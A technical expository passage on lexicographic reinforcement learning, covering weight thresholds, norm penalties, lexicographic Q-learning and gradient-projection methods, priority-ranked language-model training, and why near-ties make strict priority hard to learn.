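The two results are consistent because the corollary concerns the order of every pair of policies, while the threshold concerns only which policy comes first. Skalse and Abate point out that it is easy to find a reward that puts the right policy first, since every stationary deterministic policy is optimal for some reward. They prefer to require the full order because learning algorithms seldom find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies correctly.

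This matters in practice when the weight is just above the threshold. With w = 13, going right scores 6.4 and the private room scores 6.3. A training run that gets within 2% of the optimal score could produce either policy.

### Ethical embedding

If somebody has written the duties as a reward, an algorithm can calculate the weight. In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) call this task ethical embedding. Their ethical reward subtracts 1 for each breach of a norm and adds at most 1 for a praiseworthy action, even if nobody is obliged to perform it. They assume that at least one policy breaches no norm and earns as much praise as possible. Among such policies, they want the one with the highest return for the agent's own task, which is a lexicographic policy with the ethical reward first.

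In their example, rubbish blocks an agent's path. The agent can throw it aside, which may hit another agent, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer. It earns 20 for reaching its destination and loses 1 for every step before that. Three policies are best for some positive weight:

| Policy | Task return | Ethical return | Weights for which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.5 | up to 5.2 |
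| Avoid hitting the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Take the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The paper calls the set of return pairs in the table the convex hull. Convex Hull Value Iteration finds these pairs by storing a set of return pairs for each state, whereas ordinary value iteration stores one number. The next step is to find the weight at which the pairs with the highest and second-highest ethical returns have the same weighted return, which here is (1.43 − 0.59)/(0.24 − 0.12) = 7.

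Only the runner-up determines how large the weight must be. Throwing the rubbish aside earns much more, but it loses so much ethical return that a weight of about 5.5 is enough to make using the bin the better choice. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set the weight to 7.1 and trained an agent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates action values by trial and error. The agent learned to use the bin, and its returns settled within 1,500 episodes.

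They also use much the same argument as for the threshold above to prove that a sufficient weight exists in every finite MDP that satisfies their assumption.

### Penalties for norms in order of priority

*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) extends this approach to a ranked list of norms, with the mission last. A restraining bolt is a set of logical formulas, each with a reward attached. In this paper, each formula describes a breach of a norm, and the agent receives a penalty whenever the formula comes true. Rewarding compliance instead could lead the agent to prolong its task to collect more rewards.

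Some norms concern a sequence of events, such as reaching a market before sunset. A small automaton keeps track of each norm's formula, and the agent's state includes the state of every automaton. In an Ordered Normative Restraining Bolt, the designer supplies only the formulas and their order. A linear programme finds the smallest total penalty for which the lexicographic policy beats every other policy on the convex hull, in every state, by at least a small margin ε, which rules out ties. If the agent always starts in the same state, checking only that state is enough and takes much less computation. But as with w = 15 in the hall, the agent may then behave wrongly if it ends up in an unexpected state.

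The main test uses a merchant who gathers wood and ore to sell at a market across the map. The first norm is to reach the market before sunset, and the second is to stay out of dangerous areas, where bandits attack. The merchant must cross one dangerous area to reach the market. With only the second norm, it circles near its home until time runs out. With both, it crosses that area but avoids another one, even though the route through it offers more resources.

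The computed penalties are 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, so the less important norm has the larger penalty. This is presumably because the merchant earns its reward at the market anyway and needs little extra incentive to go there. In another test, the environment pushed the merchant towards the market, and a different norm required it to give up its goods if bandits attacked. The penalty for entering a dangerous area was then only 2.9, while the penalty for refusing to give up the goods was 67.7. The size of a penalty is therefore a poor guide to a norm's importance, because it depends on what the agent could gain from a breach in that environment.

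Computing the first pair of penalties took about two and a half hours on one processor core and used less than 256 GB of memory. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler cite the memory use as "up to 256 GB" for two norms. The computation needs so much time and memory because the hull can have as many points as there are deterministic policies, and each automaton multiplies the number of states.

This calculation is somewhat circular because the linear programme takes the returns of the lexicographic policy as an input. The designer must therefore solve the lexicographic problem before finding penalties that will make an agent solve it. Two passes of value iteration would give the policy itself with far less computation. The calculation makes most sense when the designer has a model of the environment, but the learner has no model and can handle only one reward.

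Even then, a designer with only two rewards doesn't need the whole hull. After finding the lexicographic policy in two passes, the designer can start with w = 0 and find the best policy for the weighted sum. If that policy scores higher than the lexicographic one, the designer raises w until the two tie, then repeats the search until no policy scores higher. In the version of the hall where the shortcut reduces duty by only 0.1, the weight goes from 0 to 12.9 to 36, and any weight above 36 gives the lexicographic policy.

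### Penalty methods for bi-level problems

Shen and colleagues apply the same idea to problems with a leader and a follower. Their value penalty is the amount by which the follower's return falls short of its maximum. They minimise the leader's loss plus λ times this penalty. If the leader has no variable of its own and its loss is −J2, the expression to minimise is

−J2(π) + λ·(J1\* − J1(π))

Apart from its sign and a constant, this is the weighted sum J2 + w·J1, with λ in place of w.

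Suppose the leader's loss never exceeds C/2 in absolute value. Shen and colleagues prove that with λ ≥ C/δ, an exact solution of the penalised problem leaves the follower within δ of its best return, and is the best solution for the leader among those with no larger shortfall. In the hall, the mission return is at most 18, so C is 36. To keep the duty shortfall below 0.9, and so exclude every deterministic policy that breaches a duty, λ must be above 40 under this bound. This is about three times the true threshold, because the bound uses only the overall size of the leader's loss and not the gain of each policy.

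The guarantee is approximate because the leader can change the follower's rewards continuously. The gap between the follower's best and second-best policies may then shrink towards zero, so no fixed λ excludes every wrong policy. Shen and colleagues also prove a similar guarantee for local solutions, which matters because gradient methods may find only those. This second guarantee requires that every state has some chance of being the starting state and that the leader's loss changes at a limited rate as the policy changes.

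Their second penalty, the Bellman penalty, measures how much the follower loses in each state by not choosing the actions with the highest optimal values. With this penalty, the required λ grows with 1/√δ instead of 1/δ. However, the method needs a regulariser, an extra term that leaves the follower with exactly one optimal policy. This is convenient for a leader tuning the follower's reward, but in a lexicographic problem it removes the ties that the second reward should break. If the regulariser were a small bonus for acting randomly, a large λ would push the robot towards choosing left and right about equally often, and its mission return would be about 4.55 instead of 6.4.

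### Choosing a weight without knowing the environment

The threshold depends on the transition probabilities, which a learning agent usually doesn't know. The designer can bound the possible gain in advance, since no policy can gain more than r_max/(1−γ) if the mission reward is always between 0 and r_max. But the duty gap can be arbitrarily small. Suppose an action earns an extra mission reward of 1 but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a breach with a duty reward of −1. The weight must exceed 1,000 to deter the agent, or a million if the chance is one in a million.

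Delay has a similar effect. With γ = 0.9, the weight must be above about 194 for a breach that is sure to happen 50 steps later to outweigh a mission reward of 1 now. The two-pass method also depends on the dynamics, but only to find which actions are best for duty. It doesn't have to compare duty losses with mission gains.

Choosing a very large weight to be safe slows learning. In Shen and colleagues' analysis, the number of iterations grows slightly faster than λ. Under the value penalty, guaranteeing a duty shortfall ten times smaller therefore takes more than ten times as many iterations.

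A very large weight can also make differences in mission reward smaller than the learner's estimation errors. With w = 1,000, the private room scores −882. If the learner's estimates are off by 1% of that, the error is almost 9, while the scores for going right and going left differ by only 3.7. The robot may then go left, which respects its duty but gives up more than half of the achievable mission return.

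Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler search for weights by training agents with different penalties and keeping the penalties that lead to the best behaviour. On the merchant's map, they found different penalties from the exact method but the same policy. They also use the search for Pac-Man, where the exact method is infeasible and they deliberately accept weights too weak for strict priority. But such a search reveals that a weight is too low only when an agent breaches a norm, so it should be run in a simulator or somewhere else where breaches do no harm. A breach that happens only once in a million runs will probably not show up in testing.

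## How does an agent learn such a policy from experience?

The two-pass method needs the transition probabilities and both rewards for the whole environment, which a learning agent does not have at the start. At each step the agent observes its state, its action, the two rewards and the next state, and it must estimate everything else from these samples. The estimates are never exact, which matters more here than in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the agent uses the second reward only to choose between actions that have exactly equal value under the first.

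### Lexicographic Q-learning

Q-learning keeps a table of estimated action values and corrects one entry after every step. If the agent takes action a in state s, receives the reward r and arrives in s′, the correction is

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·( r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) )

where the maximum is over all actions a′ in s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the new sample moves the old estimate.

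With two rewards, the agent keeps two tables. Skalse and colleagues leave the update for Q1 unchanged, but restrict the maximum in the update for Q2 to the actions that are nearly the best for the first reward:

all a′ with Q1(s′, a′) ≥ (highest Q1 in s′) − τ

The agent filters actions in the same way when it acts, with τ as the tolerance. It keeps the actions whose Q1 value is within τ of the highest, then keeps those among them whose Q2 value is within τ of the highest, and picks one of the remaining actions at random. With a small probability that shrinks over time, it ignores the tables and picks any action, to keep exploring.

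To see what the tolerance does, suppose a noisy sensor measures the duty reward in the hall. After some training, the duty estimates in A might be −0.02 for going left, −0.05 for going right and −0.97 for the shortcut. The true values for left and right are both 0.

- With τ = 0, only "left" passes the filter. The robot goes left and gets a mission return of 2.7, because of an error of 0.03.
- With τ = 0.1, left and right both pass, and the mission values correctly decide for right.
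- With τ = 1.5, every action passes in every room. The robot goes left and cuts through the private room for a mission return of 18, as if it had no duties.

Zoltán Gábor, Zsolt Kalmár and Csaba Szepesvári published an early algorithm of this kind in 1998. Skalse and colleagues identify it as the case τ = 0, and they add a positive tolerance and prove that the learner converges.

### When the learner converges

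The proof covers lexicographic Q-learning and two relatives, SARSA and Expected SARSA, which use the value of what the agent's current policy does next instead of a maximum. Each converges to a lexicographic policy under five conditions:

1. There are finitely many states and actions.
2. The rewards are bounded.
3. The discount factors are below 1, or every policy eventually reaches a terminal state.
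4. The learning rates for each state and action add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number. (Rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have this property.)
5. The tolerance is greater than 0 and smaller than the difference between the values of any two actions in the same state, for every reward.

The fifth condition can't be meant quite literally. Going left and going right have the same duty value, so the difference between them is 0, and no tolerance is both greater than 0 and smaller than 0. As written, the theorem would cover only problems in which the first reward never produces a tie, and in those problems the second reward would not affect the choice of action.

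A more sensible reading is that the condition presumably refers only to non-zero differences. In the appendix, Skalse and colleagues discuss two actions with exactly equal values and warn that the learner could wrongly discard one if the tolerance shrinks faster than the estimates converge, so they clearly mean to include ties. The proof also works on this reading. As the estimates of Q1 converge, the estimated values of tied actions end up within τ of each other, and those of worse actions end up more than τ below the best. From then on, the filter returns the right list in every state, and the agent learns Q2 like an ordinary Q-learner in the smaller MDP of the two-pass method.

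In the hall, the smallest non-zero difference in duty values is 1, so any tolerance below 1 is small enough. But the paper acknowledges that a designer who doesn't know the environment won't know this number. If an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an immediate breach with a duty reward of −1, its duty value is only 0.001 below that of a safe action, so a tolerance of 0.01 would still allow the risky action.

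Skalse and colleagues therefore give a second result that holds for any positive tolerance τ. In the limit, the agent's first return is at most τ/(1−γ) below the best possible, because the agent gives up at most τ at each step and the discounted sum of these losses is at most τ + γτ + γ²τ + … = τ/(1−γ). An agent that stays in one state forever and always takes an action worth τ less than the best one loses exactly this much, so no smaller bound holds in general.

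The bound can be too weak to be useful. With τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, it allows a loss of 1, so it does not rule out walking through the private room, which gives a loss of only 0.9. The robot does respect its duty with that tolerance, but we can only tell by examining the hall itself.

The second return is also at most τ/(1−γ) below that of a lexicographic policy, since permitting more actions can only help the second reward. There is no such bound for a third reward, because the tolerance may admit an action that looks slightly better for the second reward but is much worse for the third. The result also does not guarantee that the policy converges, since it might keep switching between actions whose values lie at the edge of the tolerance.

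Skalse and colleagues suggest setting the tolerance as a proportion of the highest value when the scale of the rewards is unknown, and they do this in their experiments. This method would fail in the hall, where the highest duty value is 0, because the tolerance would also be 0.

The fourth condition is a more serious limitation for duties, because it requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. The robot has to enter the private room repeatedly to learn not to enter it. The guarantee covers the policy that training eventually produces, and the paper states explicitly that it does not cover behaviour during training, so such an agent should learn in a simulator.

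### Thresholds in place of a tolerance

Some designers don't want the best possible first return and are satisfied with a fixed level of it. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, study this variant, in which every reward except the last has a threshold and all returns above the threshold count as equal. They trace the idea to Gábor and colleagues as well, whose learner stores the smaller of the threshold and the estimated value. (With thresholds too high to reach, this clipping has no effect and strict priority returns.)

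Thresholded Q-learning has been shown to fail on a very common kind of task, where the first objective is to reach a goal and the second depends on the route taken. In a simplified version of the maze used to show this, the direct route to the goal takes two steps and crosses a bad tile, while a safe detour takes four. The first objective gives a reward of 1 on arrival and nothing elsewhere, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The designer wants the agent to take the detour.

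Stepping into the goal can reach the threshold. One step further back, the value is at most 0.9 times the clipped value, so no action meets the threshold, however low the designer sets it. The agent therefore keeps improving the first objective and takes the direct route, regardless of the bad tile. Without discounting, every action that leaves the goal reachable has the full value, so the agent can again wait without losing value.

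A later variant by Li and Czarnecki, designed for urban driving, accepts every action whose value is within a fixed slack of the best action's. Tercan and Prabhu report that this variant also runs into contradictory requirements, but they leave the details to the reader. The simplified maze provides an example. At the start, the direct route is worth 0.9 and the detour 0.9³ = 0.729, so the slack must be at least 0.171 to permit the detour. On the last tile before the goal, entering the goal is worth 1 and bumping into a wall first is worth 0.9, so any slack of 0.1 or more permits the agent to stay there indefinitely. No single slack therefore both permits the detour and rules out waiting.

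Tercan and Prabhu also cite a finding by Vamplew and colleagues that the method fails when the first reward accumulates along the route. A robot with a noise limit of 10 should be more careful after making 9 units of noise than after making none, but an action value that depends only on the robot's position is the same in both cases. Adding the noise made so far to the state would help, but it would create many more states.

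Lexicographic Q-learning with a very small tolerance avoids these faults because it solves the strict problem and doesn't treat unequal returns as equal. In the maze, though, under strict priority the agent takes the direct route across the bad tile, because discounting lowers the return from arriving later.

### Learning a multiplier

Filtering requires the agent to compare all the actions available in a state, which is impossible when actions are continuous, such as the torque on a joint. Policy-gradient methods avoid this comparison by describing the policy with a list of adjustable numbers θ, often the weights of a neural network. They repeatedly change θ in the direction of the gradient, which is the direction that increases the estimated return fastest.

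For two rewards, Skalse and colleagues first improve J1 until it converges to some level k1. They then maximise J2 on the condition that J1 stays at or above k1 − τ. A standard technique turns this condition into a term of the objective:

L(θ, λ) = J2(θ) + λ·( J1(θ) − k1 + τ )

The number λ, which is never negative, is a Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm changes θ to increase L, and changes λ according to whether the policy meets the condition:

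λ ← max( 0, λ + η·( k1 − τ − J1(θ) ) )

where η is a learning rate. If the first return is too low, λ rises and the first reward counts for more in the next updates. If the first return is higher than it needs to be, λ falls.

For a fixed λ, this is again a weighted sum, but here the algorithm learns the weight from experience. When λ is below about 12.9, the robot in the hall goes to the private room, its duty return drops to −0.9, and λ rises. When λ is above 12.9, the robot goes right and λ slowly falls. λ therefore oscillates around the threshold we calculated in the previous section from the full table of returns.

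The agent can again exploit the tolerance while it is above 0. With τ = 0.09, the best policy that meets the condition cuts through the private room in one run out of ten, which raises the mission return from 6.4 to 7.56. The mathematics of the multiplier requires a positive tolerance, so Skalse and colleagues start with one and shrink it towards 0 during training.

The paper's algorithm runs the two stages together, with learning rates on separate timescales. The paper argues that running them one after the other may be slow when many different policies are optimal for the first reward. The learning rate for the second reward shrinks faster than the rate for the first, so that their ratio tends to 0, and the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy updates that depend on it. The convergence proof can then analyse each process separately, treating faster processes as already settled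 and slower ones as constant.

The result has the same guarantee as the underlying single-reward algorithm. A2C, a standard algorithm, is guaranteed to converge to near a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. PPO, another standard algorithm, is guaranteed to converge to near a global optimum, but only under strong assumptions, including two-layer networks. Even then, the error disappears only as the networks' width grows without limit.

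### The tests of 2022

Skalse and colleagues compared three lexicographic learners with three algorithms for constrained problems. The lexicographic learners were LDQN, a neural-network version of the Q-learning method, and LA2C and LPPO, which apply the multiplier method to A2C and PPO. These learners minimised a safety cost as their first priority and maximised reward as their second. The constrained algorithms were given fixed limits, such as an expected cost of at most 10. Each algorithm ran ten times in each of three environments.

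In CartSafe, the agent balances a pole on a cart and incurs a cost when the cart leaves a safe region. All three lexicographic learners became fairly safe, as did two of the constrained algorithms, RCPO and AproPO. Of these five, LDQN earned the most reward, about as much as ordinary learners. LA2C and LPPO reduced the cost further but earned less reward, as they should when cost strictly outranks reward.

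In GridNav, a large grid with unsafe squares, a random push moves the agent on one step in ten. LDQN was the safest algorithm there but earned no reward. LA2C and LPPO were about as safe as RCPO and earned more reward. In Intersection, where the agent drives a car through dense traffic, no algorithm learned to avoid collisions better than an agent acting at random, but the algorithms did learn to reach the destination more often.

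The paper describes this last result as failing "gracefully", since the agent at least improves on its second objective. That seems the wrong word when the first objective is a duty. The ranking should prevent an agent that can't find out how to avoid collisions from concentrating on arriving instead, but the filter and the multiplier protect only what the agent has already learned about the first reward.

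The comparison also depends on the cost limits set for the constrained algorithms. An algorithm with a cost limit of 10 satisfies its constraint when it incurs a cost of 10, and it might have ranked differently under a lower limit.

They also measured how training time grows with the number of rewards, using randomly generated MDPs with 256 or 512 states, 30 per trial. The number of episodes until convergence grew more slowly than the number of rewards.

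### Removing the harmful part of a gradient

Instead of adjusting a multiplier, a learner can inspect each update before making it. Let g1 and g2 be the gradients of the two returns. If g1 and g2 point in broadly compatible directions, a small step along g2 improves both returns, or at least doesn't harm the first. If the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, the step improves the second return at the expense of the first. The learner can then subtract the part of g2 that points against g1:

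d = g2 − ( (g1·g2)/|g1|² )·g1

For example, let g1 = (1, 0) and g2 = (−3, 4). Their dot product is −3, so d = (0, 4). Moving along d still improves the second return, and d is at right angles to g1.

A step of any finite size at right angles to g1 reduces the first return if that return curves downwards, just as someone on the side of a round hill who walks in a straight line at right angles to the direction of the summit ends up slightly lower. The Lexicographic Projection Algorithm (LPA) of Tercan and Prabhu therefore limits the angle between the step and g1 to at most 90 − Δ degrees. With Δ = 2, the direction in the example becomes about (0.14, 3.89), which has a small component that increases the first return.

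LPA improves the first objective until it reaches its threshold, then moves to the next and projects its gradient in this way. It stops if no direction is safe for all the objectives already satisfied. Tercan and Prabhu prove that, for smooth concave objectives and small enough steps, LPA increases the current objective without decreasing the more important ones. Expected return is generally not concave in a neural network's weights, so the proof supports the idea but doesn't generally cover reinforcement learning with neural networks.

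They tested the method on the kinds of maze where the design of thresholded Q-learning makes it fail. When the first objective was to avoid penalties from bad tiles along the way, 7 of 10 training runs found a policy that succeeded in 90% of episodes. When the first objective was to reach the goal, 4 of 10 did. That is an improvement, but a designer would have to train several agents and check each one. In a third test, the agent had to find a particular fruit in a binary tree with 32 leaves and six kinds of nutrient. Over three runs, LPA found it with a suitable Δ, while both thresholded Q-learning and projection with Δ = 0 failed.

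### LPPG-RL

*LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) returns to the simpler right-angle condition and drops the thresholds. Its learner looks for the direction closest to the gradient of the lowest-priority objective among those that, based on the gradients alone, don't reduce any higher-priority objective.

With two rewards, the formula above gives d directly. With more, removing a conflict with one gradient can create a conflict with another, so the learner has to cycle through the gradients repeatedly. Qiu and colleagues use Dykstra's iterative method, which keeps track of earlier corrections and converges to the closest safe direction. On a task with one goal and two constraints, it took 0.93 milliseconds per search, against 18.3 for the fastest of three general-purpose solvers. With 100 goals, both took about three seconds.

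The second change is that, before each update, the learner picks a random number N and considers only the N most important objectives. This helps because a projected step at right angles to g1 does not improve the first objective, which may then stay at a poor level. With two rewards, the learner pursues the first reward alone in about half the updates. If no useful direction exists for the N objectives, the learner drops the least important of them and tries again. Qiu and colleagues call this subproblem exploration.

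The test used a square map with an obstacle between the start and the goal. The agent's priorities, in order, were to stay on the map, avoid the obstacle and reach the goal. The table gives the average returns over ten runs of a million steps each. An obstacle return of 0 means no penalty.

| Method | Stay on the map | Avoid the obstacle | Reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPA | 100 | −19 | 714 |
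| LPPO | 100 | −20 | 740 |
| LPPG without subproblem exploration | 100 | −12 | 704 |
| LPPG | 98 | 0 | 427 |

Only the agent trained with the full method learned to go round the obstacle, which reduced its goal return by about 40%. Agents trained with the other methods drove through it. Qiu and colleagues explain that those agents focused on the goal early in training and never found the way round.

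In a second task there were two goals in order of priority.

| Method | Stay on the map | Avoid the obstacle | First goal | Second goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPA | 98 | 0 | 631 | 246 |
| LPPO | 100 | −10 | 753 | 382 |
| LPPG without subproblem exploration | 98 | 0 | 199 | 604 |
| LPPG | 96 | 0 | 587 | 459 |

Without subproblem exploration, the agent did much better on the second goal than on the first, so projection alone had reversed the priorities. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to unreliable gradients. Early in training the agent has visited few states, so a step that seems not to reduce performance on the first goal may actually do so. Once the agent spends its time near the second goal, it collects little data that could correct the mistake.

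The full method completed all four tasks, and did so again when the two goals changed places. But Qiu and colleagues count a task as complete or incomplete, which is closer to a threshold than to strict priority. On a strict comparison of the averages, LPA beat LPPG in the two-goal task because it stayed on the map slightly more (98 against 96), and it also scored higher on the first goal (631 against 587). These differences are smaller than the variation between runs. In the one-goal task, a strict comparison would rank the full method last, although it alone avoided the obstacle, because it scored 98 on staying on the map and the other three scored 100. Qiu and colleagues attribute that difference to leftover exploration noise, so it is a poor reason for that ranking. They also ran the competing methods themselves, and describe both as sensitive to settings that need tuning.

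A further test used a simulated humanoid whose objectives, in order of priority, were to stay upright, move forward and save energy. Over five runs, LPPG scored much higher than ordinary PPO with the default weights on moving forward (108 against 62) and used less energy. It scored slightly lower on staying upright (543 against 571), though the difference was again within the variation between runs. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the score was lower because subproblem exploration spends only part of the training on the first objective.

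To ensure that no objective gets worse, the convergence theorem limits the step size to 2·(g·d)/(L·|d|²) for each objective, where d is the step direction, g is the objective's gradient and L measures how sharply its return can curve. But when projection has just removed a conflict with g1, d is at right angles to g1, so g1·d is 0 and the largest permitted step size is 0. The theorem therefore gives no usable step size in the cases where projection matters most. LPA avoids this by adding an extra angle Δ.

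Under strict priority, both projection methods also have trouble at the best possible first return, where g1 is often zero and so no direction appears to conflict with it. The robot that can move at any speed v, with a duty reward of −v² and a mission reward of v, is an example. At v = 0 the duty gradient is 0, so the learner follows the mission gradient and the robot starts to move. The duty gradient opposes further increases in speed only after that step. The robot's speed therefore stays slightly above the 0 that strict priority requires, by an amount that depends on the step size.

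### Strict priority in training language models

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers usually have several goals for its answers and often combine them in a weighted sum. Two groups of researchers have instead tried ranking the goals by priority.

*SPA* (Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes Self-Priority Alignment, a method that ranks harmlessness or honesty first and helpfulness second, and needs no human labels. The model writes several answers to a prompt, scores each on both criteria, then writes and scores an improved answer. The method discards the prompt if the improved answer doesn't beat all the others on both scores, or if the scores vary too much to be reliable. It then forms pairs of answers and prefers the one in each pair with the higher harmlessness or honesty score,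 using helpfulness to break ties. Finally, it trains the model to make the preferred answers more likely than the others.

The rule for forming pairs is strictly lexicographic, but the training is not. Huang and colleagues say that they only approximate lexicographic optimisation, because nobody can fully optimise a large neural network for harmlessness before turning to helpfulness. Two details further weaken the priority given to harmlessness. The improved answer scores higher on both measures, so a weighted sum would give the same preference in every pair that contains it. Training also gives more weight to pairs whose answers differ more in total score. Suppose one answer scores 8 for harmlessness and 5 for helpfulness, and another scores 7 and 6. The first ranks higher, but both totals are 13, so the pair has a weight of 0 and the model learns nothing from it.

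The researchers trained two models with about 7 and 8 billion parameters on a few hundred prompts per dataset, and had GPT-4o score the answers to 500 test prompts. For the larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the harmlessness score on the SafeRLHF dataset rose from 9.62 to 9.90 and the helpfulness score from 5.23 to 7.14. A baseline that weighted harmlessness and helpfulness 9 to 1, instead of ranking them, also reached 9.90 for harmlessness but only 6.17 for helpfulness.

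Results on a second dataset, WildGuard, fit less well. Training the same model to imitate the preferred answers gave scores of 9.79 for harmlessness and 3.20 for helpfulness, against 8.85 and 6.22 for Self-Priority Alignment. Most people would choose the Self-Priority Alignment model, but the imitation model ranks higher if harmlessness takes strict priority. The scores are probably also too noisy to settle such comparisons. When the baseline's weighting of harmlessness to helpfulness rose from 7:3 to 8:2, its harmlessness score fell from 9.80 to 9.30.

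In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, Jang, Campos and Qi (2026) train models for mathematical reasoning, ranking correct answers first, good reasoning second and brevity last. They train a separate specialist model for each objective or group of objectives, then train one student model to combine the specialists' abilities.

The student writes a solution, and the method checks it against the objectives in order of priority. The specialist for the first objective the solution fails acts as its teacher. A wrong solution goes to the specialist in correct mathematics, however long it is, and only a correct and well-reasoned one can go to the specialist in brevity. The student then learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token, after the method removes the part of the teacher's correction that opposes higher-priority specialists. This is the same kind of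 projection as above, but it operates on token probabilities instead of gradients, which saves computation.

Jang and colleagues tested a model with about 30 billion parameters on three sets of competition problems, with 50 solutions per problem. They measured how much of each specialist's improvement the student kept. With two specialists, the student kept all of the gains in accuracy and reasoning quality and 46.9% of the gain in brevity. With four, it kept about 90% of the gains in accuracy and in the correctness of the reasoning, while the next best method kept about 57%. Choosing teachers by priority worked better than choosing them at random, and projection further improved results on the two top priorities, so both parts of the method seem to contribute.

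This is good evidence that a ranking can protect the most important abilities during training. But the ranking doesn't make the student's policy lexicographic, and Jang and colleagues describe the method as a local heuristic with no such guarantee. The method applies the ranking to one solution at a time, whereas strict priority concerns the expected return of the whole policy. Training the student to be brief on problems it already solves could still make it less accurate on others. The projection makes only one pass through the specialists, so it may leave some conflicts unresolved. With four specialists, the student lost about a tenth of the gain in accuracy, even though accuracy was the first priority.

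## What if strict priority leaves the second reward nothing to decide?

The second reward can influence the robot's choice only between actions that tie for best on the first. In the hall, going left and going right tie exactly, because neither ever breaches a duty. The tie breaks if a learner slightly misjudges one of the two values, or if one action really is slightly riskier. Under strict priority, the robot then takes the action that appears slightly better on duty, however much more mission reward the other would earn.

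### A tiny error in the duty values

Underestimating the duty value of going right by just 0.01, as in the Q-learning example with the noisy sensor, makes the exact rule keep only "left", which cuts the robot's mission return from 6.4 to 2.7. A tolerance of 0.05 restores the return to 6.4.

An error of a billionth would have the same effect as an error of 0.01. An overestimate would leave only "right" on the list, which happens to be the correct answer. If errors in both directions are equally likely, the exact rule has an equal chance of yielding 6.4 or 2.7, and the mission rewards don't affect which one results. More data makes the errors smaller but doesn't help, because two noisy averages are almost never exactly equal.

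Computers make such errors even when the designer knows both rewards. In standard floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly larger than 0.3. Without discounting, a route with duty penalties of 0.1 and 0.2 would therefore lose to a route with a single penalty of 0.3, although the two should tie.

The set of optimal policies can change abruptly when the first reward changes slightly. *On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization* (2023) gives a small example in which a leader chooses a number x, and a follower chooses y between 0 and 1 to minimise xy. The leader's loss is x² + y². At x = 0.001 the follower picks y = 0 and the loss is almost 0, but at x = −0.001 the follower picks y = 1 and the loss is just over 1. At x = 0 every y is equally good for the follower. The robot's estimation error acts like x, since its sign alone decides which action remains.

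### Ties that no amount of data can confirm

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in multi-armed bandits, which are single-state decision problems where a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions, called arms, and observes a noisy reward. In *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit*, Hüyük and Tekin (2019) consider two arms with the same average first reward but different average second rewards. The learner can find out which arm is better for the second reward, but it can never be sure that this arm is lexicographically optimal, because the arm's average first reward might be lower than the other's by an amount too small to detect. They call this the identifiability problem.

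Boone and Tuynman prove a more general version in their work on bias and Blackwell optimality. In their opening example, one policy earns a long-run average of 2 per step and another earns 2 + θ, where θ is unknown. The second policy is better if θ is even slightly above 0. If θ is exactly 0, the long-run averages tie and the first policy is better because it collects more reward early on, but no statistical test can establish that θ is exactly 0.

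Part of their proof applies to any definition of optimality, so it applies to the hall too. A second hall could be identical except that going right has a duty reward of −0.000000001. Strict priority requires the robot to go right in the original hall and left in the copy. A learner that stops after a finite amount of data sees practically the same data in both. If it usually stops and answers "right" in the original, it usually does so in the copy too, where the answer is wrong. A learner that is certain to stop therefore can't guarantee a small chance of error in both halls.

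Boone and Tuynman study problems in which the agent can get from any state to any other. They find that a learner can stop with a guaranteed answer if and only if exactly one policy satisfies the Bellman equations for long-run average and bias. The condition is the same whether the learner wants the best average, the best bias or a Blackwell-optimal policy. A guarantee is therefore available only when there is no tie left to break at that level, which is discouraging for anyone who wants the tie-breakers to matter.

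Still, a learner can usually be right without being able to prove it. Boone and Tuynman's algorithm, HOPE, keeps every action that is within t^(−1/4) of optimal after t steps, and they prove that its chance of recommending a wrong policy tends to 0. Estimation errors shrink faster than this tolerance, roughly like t^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, the errors are about 0.01 after 10,000 steps, while the tolerance is 0.1. After 100 million steps, the errors are about 0.0001 and the tolerance is 0.01. The tolerance stays above the errors, so the algorithm keeps actions that are truly tied. Since the tolerance also tends to 0, the algorithm eventually drops every action that is worse.

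That slow rate is a problem when the first reward represents a duty. After a million steps the tolerance is still about 0.03, which on the hall's scale would allow an action with a 3% chance of an immediate breach. The guarantee applies only in the limit, so it puts no bound on how long the robot may keep taking such chances.

### What prior knowledge can do

Extra knowledge can remove the problem. If the designer knows that moves in the hall never fail and that every duty reward is either 0 or −1, the robot can round an estimate of −0.01 to 0. That knowledge rules out the nearly identical hall, so enough data will confirm the tie.

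Hüyük and Tekin show how much such knowledge can help in a bandit. They measure regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing a lexicographically optimal arm. If the learner knows the average reward of such an arm for every objective, its expected regret stays below a fixed bound however long it plays. It keeps the arms whose observed averages are close enough to all the known values, and tries every arm again if none qualifies. For the robot, this would mean knowing in advance that the right mission return is 6.4, as well as that a perfect duty return of 0 is possible. Without prior knowledge, their method's guaranteed regret grows like T^(2/3) over T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. Ordinary bandit algorithms with one reward achieve √T. After a million rounds, these rates are 10,000 and 1,000, though the first is only an upper bound and a better method may exist.

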